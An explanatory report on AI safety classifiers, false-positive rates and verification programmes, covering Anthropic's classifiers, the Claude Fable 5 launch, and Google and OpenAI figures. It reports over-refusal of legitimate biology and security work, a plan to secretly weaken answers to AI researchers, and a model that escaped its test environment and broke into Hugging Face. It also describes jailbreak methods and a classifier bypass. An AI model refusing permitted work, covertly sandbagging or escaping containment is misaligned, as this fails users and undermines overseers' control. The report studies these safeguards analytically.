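The 4.4% also came from a fixed set of attacks, whereas people adapt. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack the chemical weapons version for a week. No one got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The contest made attacks easier than normal because participants got automatic feedback on whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week.

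### The two-stage successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes rebuilding the system in three steps. The first step replaced the separate checks on questions and answers with an exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with the conversation that led to it. Attackers had exploited the separate checks by breaking a harmful request into innocent-looking parts or by getting the model to disguise its answer. The exchange classifier halved the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses, but it needed 50% more computing than the older pair of classifiers.

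To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues next had a smaller classifier check every exchange and pass only the suspicious ones, about 10%, to a larger classifier.

The third step replaced the small classifier with a linear probe. As a language model writes, it produces large sets of internal numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training and adds up the results to get a score. Claude has to calculate the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. The probe also averages its scores over a stretch of text so that one odd word doesn't trigger it.

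In the finished system, the probe escalates about 5.5% of exchanges to a second-stage classifier built from Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then averages the two scores, weighting the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%, and refuses if the result is too high. The combination works better than either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the oldest design | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 test queries | Share of real traffic refused |
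|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, with a small classifier first | 28% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe first | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The final system is by far the cheapest, but it refuses somewhat more traffic than the two designs before it.

### Why a second stage relaxes the trade-off

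Suppose the final system handles a million exchanges, of which ten are harmful. The probe escalates about 55,000 exchanges to the second stage, which refuses about 500. If the probe worked alone at the same threshold, it would refuse all 55,000. To refuse only 500, it would need a much higher threshold and would miss more attacks.

When a second stage checks the requests that the probe flags, a false positive from the probe uses a little more computing instead of causing a refusal. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares this escalation to passing a request up to a manager. The developer can therefore make the first stage very sensitive without annoying users. An unemployment agency could not do this in 2020, because the claims it flagged went into a queue of paperwork.

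The second stage's task is also easier because harmful exchanges are less rare there. If the probe forwards all ten harmful exchanges, they make up 1 in 5,500 of the exchanges at that stage, compared with 1 in 100,000 of all traffic. For the same reason, a failed identity check was much more likely to indicate fraud when the claim already looked suspicious.

A harmful exchange that the probe misses never reaches the second stage, so the system can't catch more than the probe does. If the probe catches 98% of attacks and the second stage catches 97% of those, the system catches about 95% of attacks. The developer still has to set a threshold for the final score, and every false positive at that stage is a refusal.

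### 1,736 hours of attacks

Cunningham and colleagues tested each design by paying outsiders to break it. Participants looked for one method that would get all eight forbidden questions answered. An AI grader compared each answer with the key points from a model without safeguards, and treated it as a success if it scored at least half as well. An attack that succeeded on more than five questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability. Rewards rose with the number of questions answered, up to $35,000.

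Participants made about 198,000 attempts against the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours. No attack got the system to answer all eight questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model.

That is a strong result, but one discovery is too few to rank the designs with confidence. If discoveries occur at random, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per 1,000 attempts, which includes the oldest design's 0.019. The rewards and four of the eight questions also changed between campaigns, so the tests were not equally hard.

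Paid volunteers may not be the most capable attackers. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the earlier two-stage design, though they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

Even a successful jailbreak may produce poor answers. Anthropic reported that some jailbreak methods cut a model's score on a test of graduate-level science from 74% to 32%. Worse answers reduce the average harm of a false negative, but other methods lowered the model's performance less, and attackers can look for those.

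### What a refusal rate of 0.05% means

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. It counts every refused query, harmful or not, so it slightly overstates how often the system refused harmless ones. Anthropic called it an 87% drop from the original classifiers' 0.38%, but that figure came from an older model and different traffic. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the older design on newer traffic, it refused 0.073%. Compared with that rate, the improvement is about a third.

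The original figure was also imprecise. An increase of 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations is only 19 extra refusals, and Anthropic acknowledged that the increase was not statistically significant.

A sample of 5,000 conversations is far too small to measure a refusal rate of 0.05% accurately. On average, it would contain 2.5 refusals, and there is an 8% chance that it would contain none (0.9995^5,000), so finding none would not rule out that rate. If it contained two, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.005% to 0.14%. To measure the rate to within a fifth of its true value, a developer needs about 96 refusals, which would take about 190,000 conversations.

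Many published tests are much smaller. *BioFirewall* (2026), which proposes a screen for AI agents that design genetic sequences, reports no refusals among 288 legitimate research items. *BioFirewall* correctly adds that the true refusal rate could still be about 1%, which is 20 times 0.05%.

A classifier with a low false positive rate can also have very low precision, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of harmful requests and flags 0.05% of benign ones. The table shows how it would classify 10 million requests.

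| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Benign requests | 5,000 | 9,994,900 | 9,999,900 |
| Total | 5,095 | 9,994,905 | 10,000,000 |

Only about 1 in 54 of this classifier's flags is correct. It is 1,900 times as likely to flag a harmful request as a benign one, compared with 18 times for the invented fraud screen, but harmful requests are far rarer than fraud.

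If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, about 1 flag in 6 is correct, but if only 1 request in a million is harmful, that falls to about 1 flag in 530. The true rate of harmful requests is uncertain, but Anthropic's trial suggests an upper limit. If the system caught 95% of harmful requests and refused 0.05% of all traffic, at most 1 request in 1,900 was harmful.

By the threshold rule, refusing flagged requests at a precision of 1 in 54 does more good than harm if missing a harmful request is more than 53 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. That condition seems easy to meet for weapons capable of mass killing, since most people who are wrongly refused lose only some time. Closing an account after a single flag would be much harder to justify, because the company would punish about 53 innocent users for every guilty one.

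### Why the average hides specialists

Suppose 1% of requests come from biologists, and the classifier refuses 4% of theirs but only 0.01% of everyone else's. The overall refusal rate is 0.05%. A biologist who makes 50 requests a week has an 87% chance of at least one refusal, compared with 0.5% for any other user who makes as many.

The harm can go beyond refusals if a company investigates users who set off the classifier repeatedly, as Anthropic has suggested it could. If flags are independent, an ordinary user in this example has less than a 1 in 2 million chance of two flags in ten requests. A biologist has about a 6% chance, so the company would mostly investigate biologists.

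Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in their 2025 chemistry classifiers. On 1,000 real conversations about chemistry, the classifiers blocked 3.4% that the model would have answered, about nine times the average increase. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 26% of those in GPQA, which are written for experts. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, so the small ones may have made some of them because they handled advanced chemistry poorly.

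Cunningham and colleagues noticed that their probe, used alone, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. The second stage may correct much of this, but the 0.05% average does not show how much.

#### Biologists

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence on biology. It contains 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 tasks that conceal a hazard, usually in an attached data file. In one routine task, the user requests molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, as a scientist developing antivenom might. The researchers ran each task three times on 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it use tools. The models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

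The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly all refused routine tasks more often. On this test, a refused task was therefore slightly more likely to be harmless than dangerous.

Most refusals came from the companies' filters, before the model began the task. OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks given to GPT-5.5, and the model refused another 4%. Wintermute and colleagues think the filters were reacting to alarming words, which the routine tasks contained and the hazardous ones avoided. Combinations that refused more tasks of one kind also refused more of the other, with a correlation of 0.91. They therefore seem to differ mainly in strictness, and much less in how well they tell dangerous tasks from ordinary research.

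Anthropic's Opus models were the strictest on both sets of tasks. They are newer than the model behind the 0.05% figure and may have had stricter filters, so the two results don't contradict each other. But the two results illustrate that a biologist may learn little from a company's average.

Wintermute and colleagues chose routine tasks with worrying vocabulary, so these rates are not typical of a biologist's everyday work. They also say that a careful developer might reasonably refuse some of these tasks. A filter that reads only the request is unlikely to find a hazard hidden in a file. When the researchers asked models to judge whether a task was safe, some models caught slightly more of the hazards, but the filters had blocked so many tasks that there were few judgements to count.

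Newer models may do better. xAI reports that its Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of the hazardous tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones, and that no other model tested exceeded 50% on both. The company was promoting its own model, but the figures at least show that a system can refuse a larger share of hazardous tasks than of routine ones.

Measuring both errors together matters because a developer can reduce either one just by moving the threshold. *BioTIER* (2026), another biology benchmark, cites a test of 32 language models in which those that blocked more toxic prompts also tended to reject more harmless ones. It also cites evidence that training a model to reason about requests in a structured way can reduce wrongful refusals without making the model less safe. BioTIER includes benign, dual-use and high-risk prompts. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says the best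 models refuse over 90% of the high-risk ones.

#### Security staff

People who defend computer systems have a similar problem, because they discuss the same techniques as attackers. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 prompts from a competition in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. Every request had a legitimate purpose, but the models refused 12.2% of them. They refused 43.8% of requests to strengthen a system against attack, 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software, and no requests to analyse logs.

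The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation, such as being on the defending team, and 11.6% of the rest. When Campbell and colleagues removed the mention from the requests that had it, refusals fell to 13.7%. The remaining gap may arise because people who mention authorisation ask for riskier things. Attackers often invent a good reason for asking, so the models may have learned to treat a stated reason as a sign of risk.

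The study tested models from 2024, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and measured refusals by the models themselves, without separate classifiers. It also counted vague, unhelpful answers as refusals. Its percentages are therefore a poor guide to current products, though the later biology results suggest that the problem of shared vocabulary persists.

### Figures from Google and OpenAI

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They stated the weights behind their threshold, which few developers or agencies do: 50 for the rate of false positives on ordinary prompts, 5 for the rate of missed attacks, and 2 for the rate of false positives on harmless security questions that resemble attacks.

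The tenfold weight on false positives applies to error rates, not to individual errors. If 1 request in 100,000 is an attack, one percentage point of benign traffic contains about 100,000 times as many requests as one percentage point of attacks. In that case, the weights imply that missing one attack is about 10,000 times as bad as flagging one ordinary prompt.

Kramár and colleagues gave security questions a low weight because they considered occasional mistakes on them acceptable. But the data they used to set the threshold contained no such questions, so the weight affected only the final scoring. The probe they selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts, 6.7% of harmless security questions and 11.5% of longer harmless conversations about security.

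A two-stage design relied on the probe's score when it was very high or very low, and sent only the uncertain cases, about 8%, to a full Gemini model. This combination made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or the Gemini model alone. Unlike in Anthropic's system, a harmless prompt that the probe confidently flags gets no second check.

OpenAI has also used several layers. According to NeuralTrust, a security company, GPT-5.6 introduced classifiers that read the model's activations and pause an answer while a second check determines whether it should continue. OpenAI has also tried to respond less drastically to suspicious requests. When it released GPT-5 in 2025, it argued that choosing only between answering and refusing works badly for biology and security, because a general answer may be safe when a detailed one is not. It trained the model to give the most helpful answer its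 safety rules allow.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It warns that the extra checks may slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security, but does not estimate how often. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published two days later, says that Astra handles unsafe requests better and refuses fewer harmless ones, but it doesn't give rates either.

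OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk. This fits the threshold rule if misuse is more common among those accounts. But if the company identifies them partly by past flags, security staff could face a stricter model because a classifier wrongly flagged them earlier.

| System | Legitimate requests flagged or refused | Attacks that got through |
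|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 0.38 points more of real traffic | 4.4% of computer-generated jailbreaks |
| Anthropic, 2026 | At most 0.05% of real traffic | One high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts |
| Google's selected probe | 0.7% of coding prompts, 6.7% of security questions | 8.6% of plain attacks, 42.5% of attacks disguised by an AI model |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | No rate given | 8.5% of cybersecurity jailbreak tests |

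The scores in the table don't establish which company has the best safeguards. Anthropic's classifiers screen for weapons information, which rarely comes up in ordinary conversation, while Google's probe must separate cyberattacks from everyday programming. OpenAI attributes Astra's score to training the model rather than to separate classifiers. Each company also chose its own attacks. A fair comparison would test every system on the same attacks and the same legitimate work, as Wintermute and colleagues did for biology, and report the refusal rate separately for each profession.

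## Claude Fable 5: wide filters, complaints and exemptions

In June 2026 Anthropic released the model Claude Fable 5 with filters it had deliberately made stricter than it wanted. Within three days, users were complaining about false positives, and a reported false negative had led the US government to intervene. Anthropic then spent months loosening the filters and deciding whom to exempt from them.

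### The launch and the safety margin

On 9 June Anthropic launched the same underlying model under two names. It made Fable 5 generally available with strong safeguards, and released Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend important software.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic was also worried about biology. In one test, its models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell better than software built specifically for work on proteins. Gene therapies use such viruses, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous one.

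Fable 5's classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, in which a competitor uses a model's answers to train its own model.

In cybersecurity, the classifiers block clearly harmful requests and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find a vulnerability. They also block a safety margin of requests that are probably benign but have a small chance of being harmful. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It expected the change to block many more legitimate requests and accepted that in order to miss fewer harmful ones.

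A wide margin also limits what a jailbreak can achieve. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, and everything the developer wants to stop scores above 60. The threshold would be 60 without a margin, and a wide margin might lower it to 30. If an attacker finds a way to reword requests that lowers their scores by 20 points, a harmful request that used to score 70 now scores 50, which would pass a threshold of 60 but not one of 30. With the margin, the trick lets through only requests that used to score between 30 and 50, which are probably benign.

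Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets the model to do one specific dangerous thing, and a universal jailbreak gets it to do a whole class of them. In the example, a trick that lowered scores by 60 points would let through requests that used to score up to 90. Real tricks lower some scores more than others, so one that has little effect on most requests might still let a dangerous one through. The margin makes that less likely but can't rule it out.

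Testers had not found a universal jailbreak by launch. An external bug bounty produced none in over 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions. It had previously blocked only a narrow set related to bioweapons, and it was no longer certain that this was enough. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) later explained that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. People who wanted the model for other work therefore got it sooner, while the broad block mostly burdened biologists.

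### Fallback instead of refusal

When a classifier flagged a request, the system passed it to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, and told the user about the switch, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

A fallback harms an honest user less than a refusal does, so the threshold rule justifies it at a lower probability of harm. Suppose that answering a harmful request does $10,000 of harm on average, a refusal costs an honest user $5 in wasted time, and the fallback's weaker answer costs them $1. Refusing is then justified if the chance that a request is harmful exceeds about 1 in 2,000, and falling back if it exceeds about 1 in 10,000.

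This assumes that the weaker model gives an attacker no help. If it could provide half of what the attacker wanted, a fallback would prevent only half the harm, and the threshold would double to about 1 in 5,000.

The weaker models also improve over time. Anthropic judged its later Opus 5.5 capable enough in biology to need classifiers similar to Fable's. Flagged biology requests to Opus 5.5 now go to the older Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

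Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes several inconveniences. After a classifier triggers a fallback to a weaker model, the conversation stays on that model until the user switches back. The original request may then trigger the classifier again because it is still part of the conversation. The classifiers check everything the model reads, so a file or web page can cause a fallback even if the user typed nothing suspicious. Developers who use the model through Anthropic's API get no fallback unless they set it up.

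Some users also pay for blocked requests. To disrupt coordinated attacks, Anthropic charges for requests that its biology and distillation classifiers stop before the model has written anything. The charge makes each attempt more expensive, which matters to an attacker who needs thousands of them, but honest users also pay it when a classifier blocks them by mistake. Anthropic said in September that false positives were rarest in the categories it charges for, but did not give the rates.

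A benchmark result gives a rough idea of how much the safeguards reduce performance. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* introduced Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, another pair of names for one underlying model. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of coding tasks. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its safeguards on and Opus 4.8 completing the flagged cybersecurity tasks. Random variation may explain some of that five-point gap.

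### How often the filters caught harmless requests

At launch, Anthropic wrote that the safeguards triggered "on average, in less than 5% of sessions" and that, in its early data, more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback.

The 5% is an upper limit and includes both correct and mistaken flags. It is also a share of sessions, which can contain many requests, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.05% of queries that Anthropic's weapons classifiers refused in the December 2025 trial. If every session had 20 requests and flags were independent, flagging 5% of sessions would mean flagging about 0.26% of requests.

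As with the 0.05% figure, the rate among specialists can be much higher than this average. If 4% of sessions involved biology or chemistry, all of them could fall back without exceeding Anthropic's limit.

An independent test, seconds0.pages.dev's *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, shows how strict the biology filter was. It used 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, 15 from each of eight subjects. The tester ran each question separately and asked for only the letter of the answer. Fable 5's classifiers blocked 43 of the 120 questions (36%), while Opus 4.8 answered all of them.

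| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The classifiers blocked introductory biology more often than virology, although virology is much closer to the research Anthropic feared. This fits the company's account that it had blocked almost all biology at launch.

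The 36% depends on the choice of subjects, so it is not an estimate of the block rate for ordinary traffic. The results for single subjects are also rough, because each had only 15 questions. All 15 high-school biology questions were blocked, which suggests a true block rate of at least about 78% for questions like these. None of the 15 computer security questions were blocked, but the true rate could be as high as about 22%. The computer security questions also tested knowledge, while Anthropic's classifiers may react mainly to requests for working code.

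In this test, a blocked request returned an error message instead of an answer from Opus 4.8. The tester warned that one such error could halt a larger job shared by several AI agents. The tester added that Anthropic could retune the classifiers at any time, so the results apply only to the time of the test.

### A safeguard that users could not see

pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a swift backlash from AI researchers over the rerouting of questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

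The loudest objection concerned a fourth category, requests about developing frontier AI models. Anthropic had mentioned in the model's system card, a long technical document, that Fable 5 would detect these requests and make its answers less effective without telling the user. Wired reported on 11 June that Anthropic was dropping the secrecy. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) collects the company's statements.

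Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. The company could target an invisible one more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false positives. It apologised for choosing the invisible safeguard, which it called "the wrong tradeoff".

The reasoning resembles the case for keeping fraud rules secret, and it has some merit. But an honest user who never learns that a classifier flagged their request is worse off than one who is refused. A researcher who receives a deliberately weakened answer may trust it, or spend days looking for a mistake in their own work. They also can't report the error, so the developer loses its best source of information about false positives. Anthropic's claim of very few false positives would have been hard for anyone outside the company to check.

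From then on, flagged requests about AI development were to fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, and API developers would receive a reason. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the category. Anthropic kept the category, which still covers a narrow set of tasks such as designing AI chips and building systems that train a model across many computers.

### The Amazon bypass and the export controls

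On 12 June the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them.

The order barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Tom's Hardware reported that this included Anthropic's non-citizen staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans.

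Anthropic called the decision a misunderstanding. In the statement reposted as *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), it described the bypass as narrow and said the bypass had revealed only minor, already known vulnerabilities. It warned that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new model releases.

Anthropic's later tests supported its account. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government. It also reported that government researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

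If weaker models could do the same work, the bypass gave an attacker almost nothing new. Anthropic classed it as a minor jailbreak that had reached only the safety margin. A cautious official could still have worried that a method that worked on harmless tasks might, with some effort, work on dangerous ones, since there had been little time to check in the three days after the launch.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure applies only to this technique, so it is weak evidence of how many harmful requests the classifier catches overall. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension.

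The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not publish how many more. By the threshold rule alone, this looks like a poor choice, because programmers got more false positives to block something Anthropic itself considered nearly harmless. But if the new classifier was required for the controls to be lifted, most users gained from it, because they would otherwise not have had Fable 5 at all.

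Part of the trouble was that the government and the industry had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its proposal scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- How much does it add to what existing tools, including weaker models, can already do?
- How many different harmful tasks does it work for?
- How little skill and effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
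- How easily can other people find it?

The first two questions concern the harm a successful attacker could do, and the others how soon and how often attacks would happen. Together they give a rough estimate of the harm from a false negative. The Amazon bypass would score low on the first question, whatever its scores on the others.

### Retuning in August and September

Anthropic announced a new biology classifier on 7 August. The company had revised the classifier's written rules to describe permitted uses in detail, and had asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then used the rules to produce new training examples and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%.

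The new version was meant to answer everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, and to give doctors and nurses more help. It still diverted requests about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules. Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Useful drug research can involve dangerous compounds. For example, scientists developed captopril, a blood pressure drug, by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

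The 85% figure implies that the first classifier was very imprecise. If the new version still caught every harmful or ambiguous request that the old one caught, those requests made up at most 15% of the original fallbacks. Anthropic was now willing to let Fable 5 answer the other 85% or more.

But Anthropic published no figure for the harmful requests that either version missed. It reported only that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and ambiguous research. The effect of the 85% reduction on missed requests is therefore unclear. If the old classifier diverted 1,000 requests, 100 of them correctly, and the new one diverts 150, those 150 could include all 100 or only some of them.

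| | Correctly diverted | Wrongly diverted | Newly missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old classifier | 100 | 900 | – |
| New classifier, if it misses nothing new | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| New classifier, if it misses 30 more | 70 | 80 | 30 |

Both versions of the new classifier reduce fallbacks by 85%, but the second lets 30 more dangerous requests through. Anthropic could have settled the question by running both classifiers on the same harmful test requests and publishing the two catch rates.

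In September Anthropic described the improvement differently, as 85% fewer flags on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine, which is a narrower claim than 85% fewer biology fallbacks overall.

The same month, Fable 5.1 brought looser cybersecurity filters. Anthropic told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Some of the reduction came from a new policy that let the model look for software vulnerabilities but not write code to exploit them. Finding vulnerabilities was most of what the Amazon bypass had achieved in June. Anthropic had trained a classifier against that behaviour, and within three months it allowed much of it for everyone.

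The filters still diverted exploit writing, searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, and penetration testing, which means trying to break into a system with its owner's permission. Anthropic and its outside testers found no critical jailbreak of the new safeguards, but Anthropic again did not report the rate of missed attacks.

### Anthropic's exemptions for verified users

A developer can verify some users and filter them less strictly than the public. Suppose 5% of the public's requests for exploit code are malicious, compared with 0.05% of those from verified security staff. If helping an attacker does 100 times as much harm as turning away a defender, blocking does less harm than answering when more than about 1% of requests are malicious. The developer should then block the public's requests and answer those from verified staff.

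As of early December 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers, all of which include the most capable Mythos models.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids |
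| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but reviews are running late | None |

The application rules for Defense Access make sense because an exempted account is worth stealing. An individual applicant needs a paid account, a physical government photo ID and a description of their security work, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation has to give its registration details. It must also confirm that staff log in with more than a password and that it replaces its API keys, the codes that let software use the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December, Defense Access will require a login method that resists phishing and will no longer allow long-lived keys.

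Red Team Access also requires background checks and organisation-controlled devices. An established testing firm can qualify with one recognised credential, such as an industry accreditation. A smaller firm without such a credential must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers, and show a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic and the US government together review every application for Specialized Access.

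Waiting times for approval have varied. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, reported that an earlier Claude model blocked a researcher one morning and that Anthropic approved the researcher about three hours later. The newsletter considered the block correct and thought Anthropic gave approval because the researcher had published work tied to a known organisation. In July Anthropic aimed to decide within two business days. By October the target was seven, according to an earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

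Several groups cannot get full access:

- People on free accounts cannot apply, and independent researchers cannot go beyond Defense Access.
- Anthropic may turn away organisations whose identity or work it can't confirm, or whose government could compel them to hand over access.
- It is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.
- Approved firms can't yet use the exemption in products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

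In April, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* form also excluded organisations whose contracts forbade any data retention, because the programme requires Anthropic to retain data to look for misuse. Some of these organisations can now join through an exemption. Anthropic has also built a system that looks for misuse while the data stays in the customer's cloud storage. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* on 24 November that the system had entered public beta.

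Approval does not remove every block. All tiers prohibit extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. In an email published by Fintable (2026), Anthropic's safeguards team told one applicant that ransomware development would stay blocked whatever their status. The team also offered a form for reporting suspected false positives and promised that staff would review the specific block. Verified users therefore have a way to get a person to look at their case, which many unemployment claimants lacked in 2020.

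Biologists waited longer for their own programme. In July Anthropic offered grants for research on rare diseases and said that projects held up by the biology classifiers might get exemptions. By September it had enrolled the first participants in a Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government. Only a set of US organisations could then use Mythos 5.1, for either biology or cybersecurity.

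The life sciences programme gives verified organisations access for their own research and development, so it may not help a biologist who works alone. In November Anthropic offered its newest model's advanced biology and cybersecurity capabilities only through the two verification programmes (*Claude Mythos 5.2*).

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI runs a similar scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. It started in February 2026 with automated identity checks and then added tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme is now part of a product line called Daybreak and has two tiers, Daybreak Blue for defensive work such as malware analysis and Daybreak Red for advanced security testing.

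Individuals must be at least 18, pay for an account and pass an identity check. The check includes a government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Individuals also need a physical security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. OpenAI gave existing members until 1 October to meet the account-security rules or lose access. Organisations go through a separate review.

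Individuals can't normally get Daybreak Red, and OpenAI says Blue alone does not reduce refusals on its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. An independent researcher therefore has to choose between the best model and the looser filter. Anthropic is more generous here, since its Defense Access includes Mythos 5.2. OpenAI's programme is also unavailable in some regions, and approved users may not extend their access to customers.

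OpenAI's main guide to the programme gives no target time for a decision. If an applicant fails the identity check, support staff can't overturn the result or explain the checks behind it, so a wrongly rejected applicant has little basis for an appeal. OpenAI also found a fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts. It apologised, but those users had to apply again with no guarantee of approval.

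### What security researchers object to

*The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), written for Cisco's security research group Talos, argued that these filters burden defenders instead of attackers. When a model refuses to decode a piece of malware, the defender has to decode it by hand, possibly in the middle of an attack, while the attacker can use a freely downloadable model with fewer restrictions.

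Bianco's main example was a July 2026 incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its controlled environment during a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When Hugging Face asked its usual cloud model to help investigate, the model refused. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, but the refusal had delayed its response. Few organisations have the expertise to make that switch in an emergency.

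The argument is strongest for tasks that open models already do well. Blocking those tasks slows defenders and barely hinders attackers, and Anthropic's own tests of the Amazon bypass show that its filters covered some such tasks. The argument is weaker for abilities that only the most advanced models have, because filters do keep those from attackers. Bianco thought the gap between open and closed models had mostly disappeared. If so, fewer tasks are worth blocking, and developers should check regularly which ones still are.

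Verification partly addresses the objection, but only for people who apply in advance. A two-day wait is reasonable for a security team planning its year but too long for one already under attack. Bianco advised organisations to track how often their models refuse and either keep a fallback ready or use a model that won't refuse.

Another practitioner's post, *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content*, compared Anthropic's programme to the checks banks run on customers. Banks learn what normal activity looks like and investigate whatever stands out. Offensive security work always stands out, so honest testers attract the same attention as criminals. The post also questioned whether Anthropic's motive was safety or protection from lawsuits.

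Anthropic has repeatedly acknowledged that the false positives are frustrating, but says broad filters let it release the model to everyone else sooner. OpenAI concedes that its identity and professional checks won't prevent all misuse, but argues that, combined with its other safeguards, they reduce the risk enough to give more defenders access to powerful tools. Bianco wrote before Anthropic loosened its cybersecurity filters in September and opened its Mythos models to verified individuals in October. Those changes shortened the list of blocked tasks, but a defender without approval who needs to analyse an exploit during an attack may still get the weaker model's answer.
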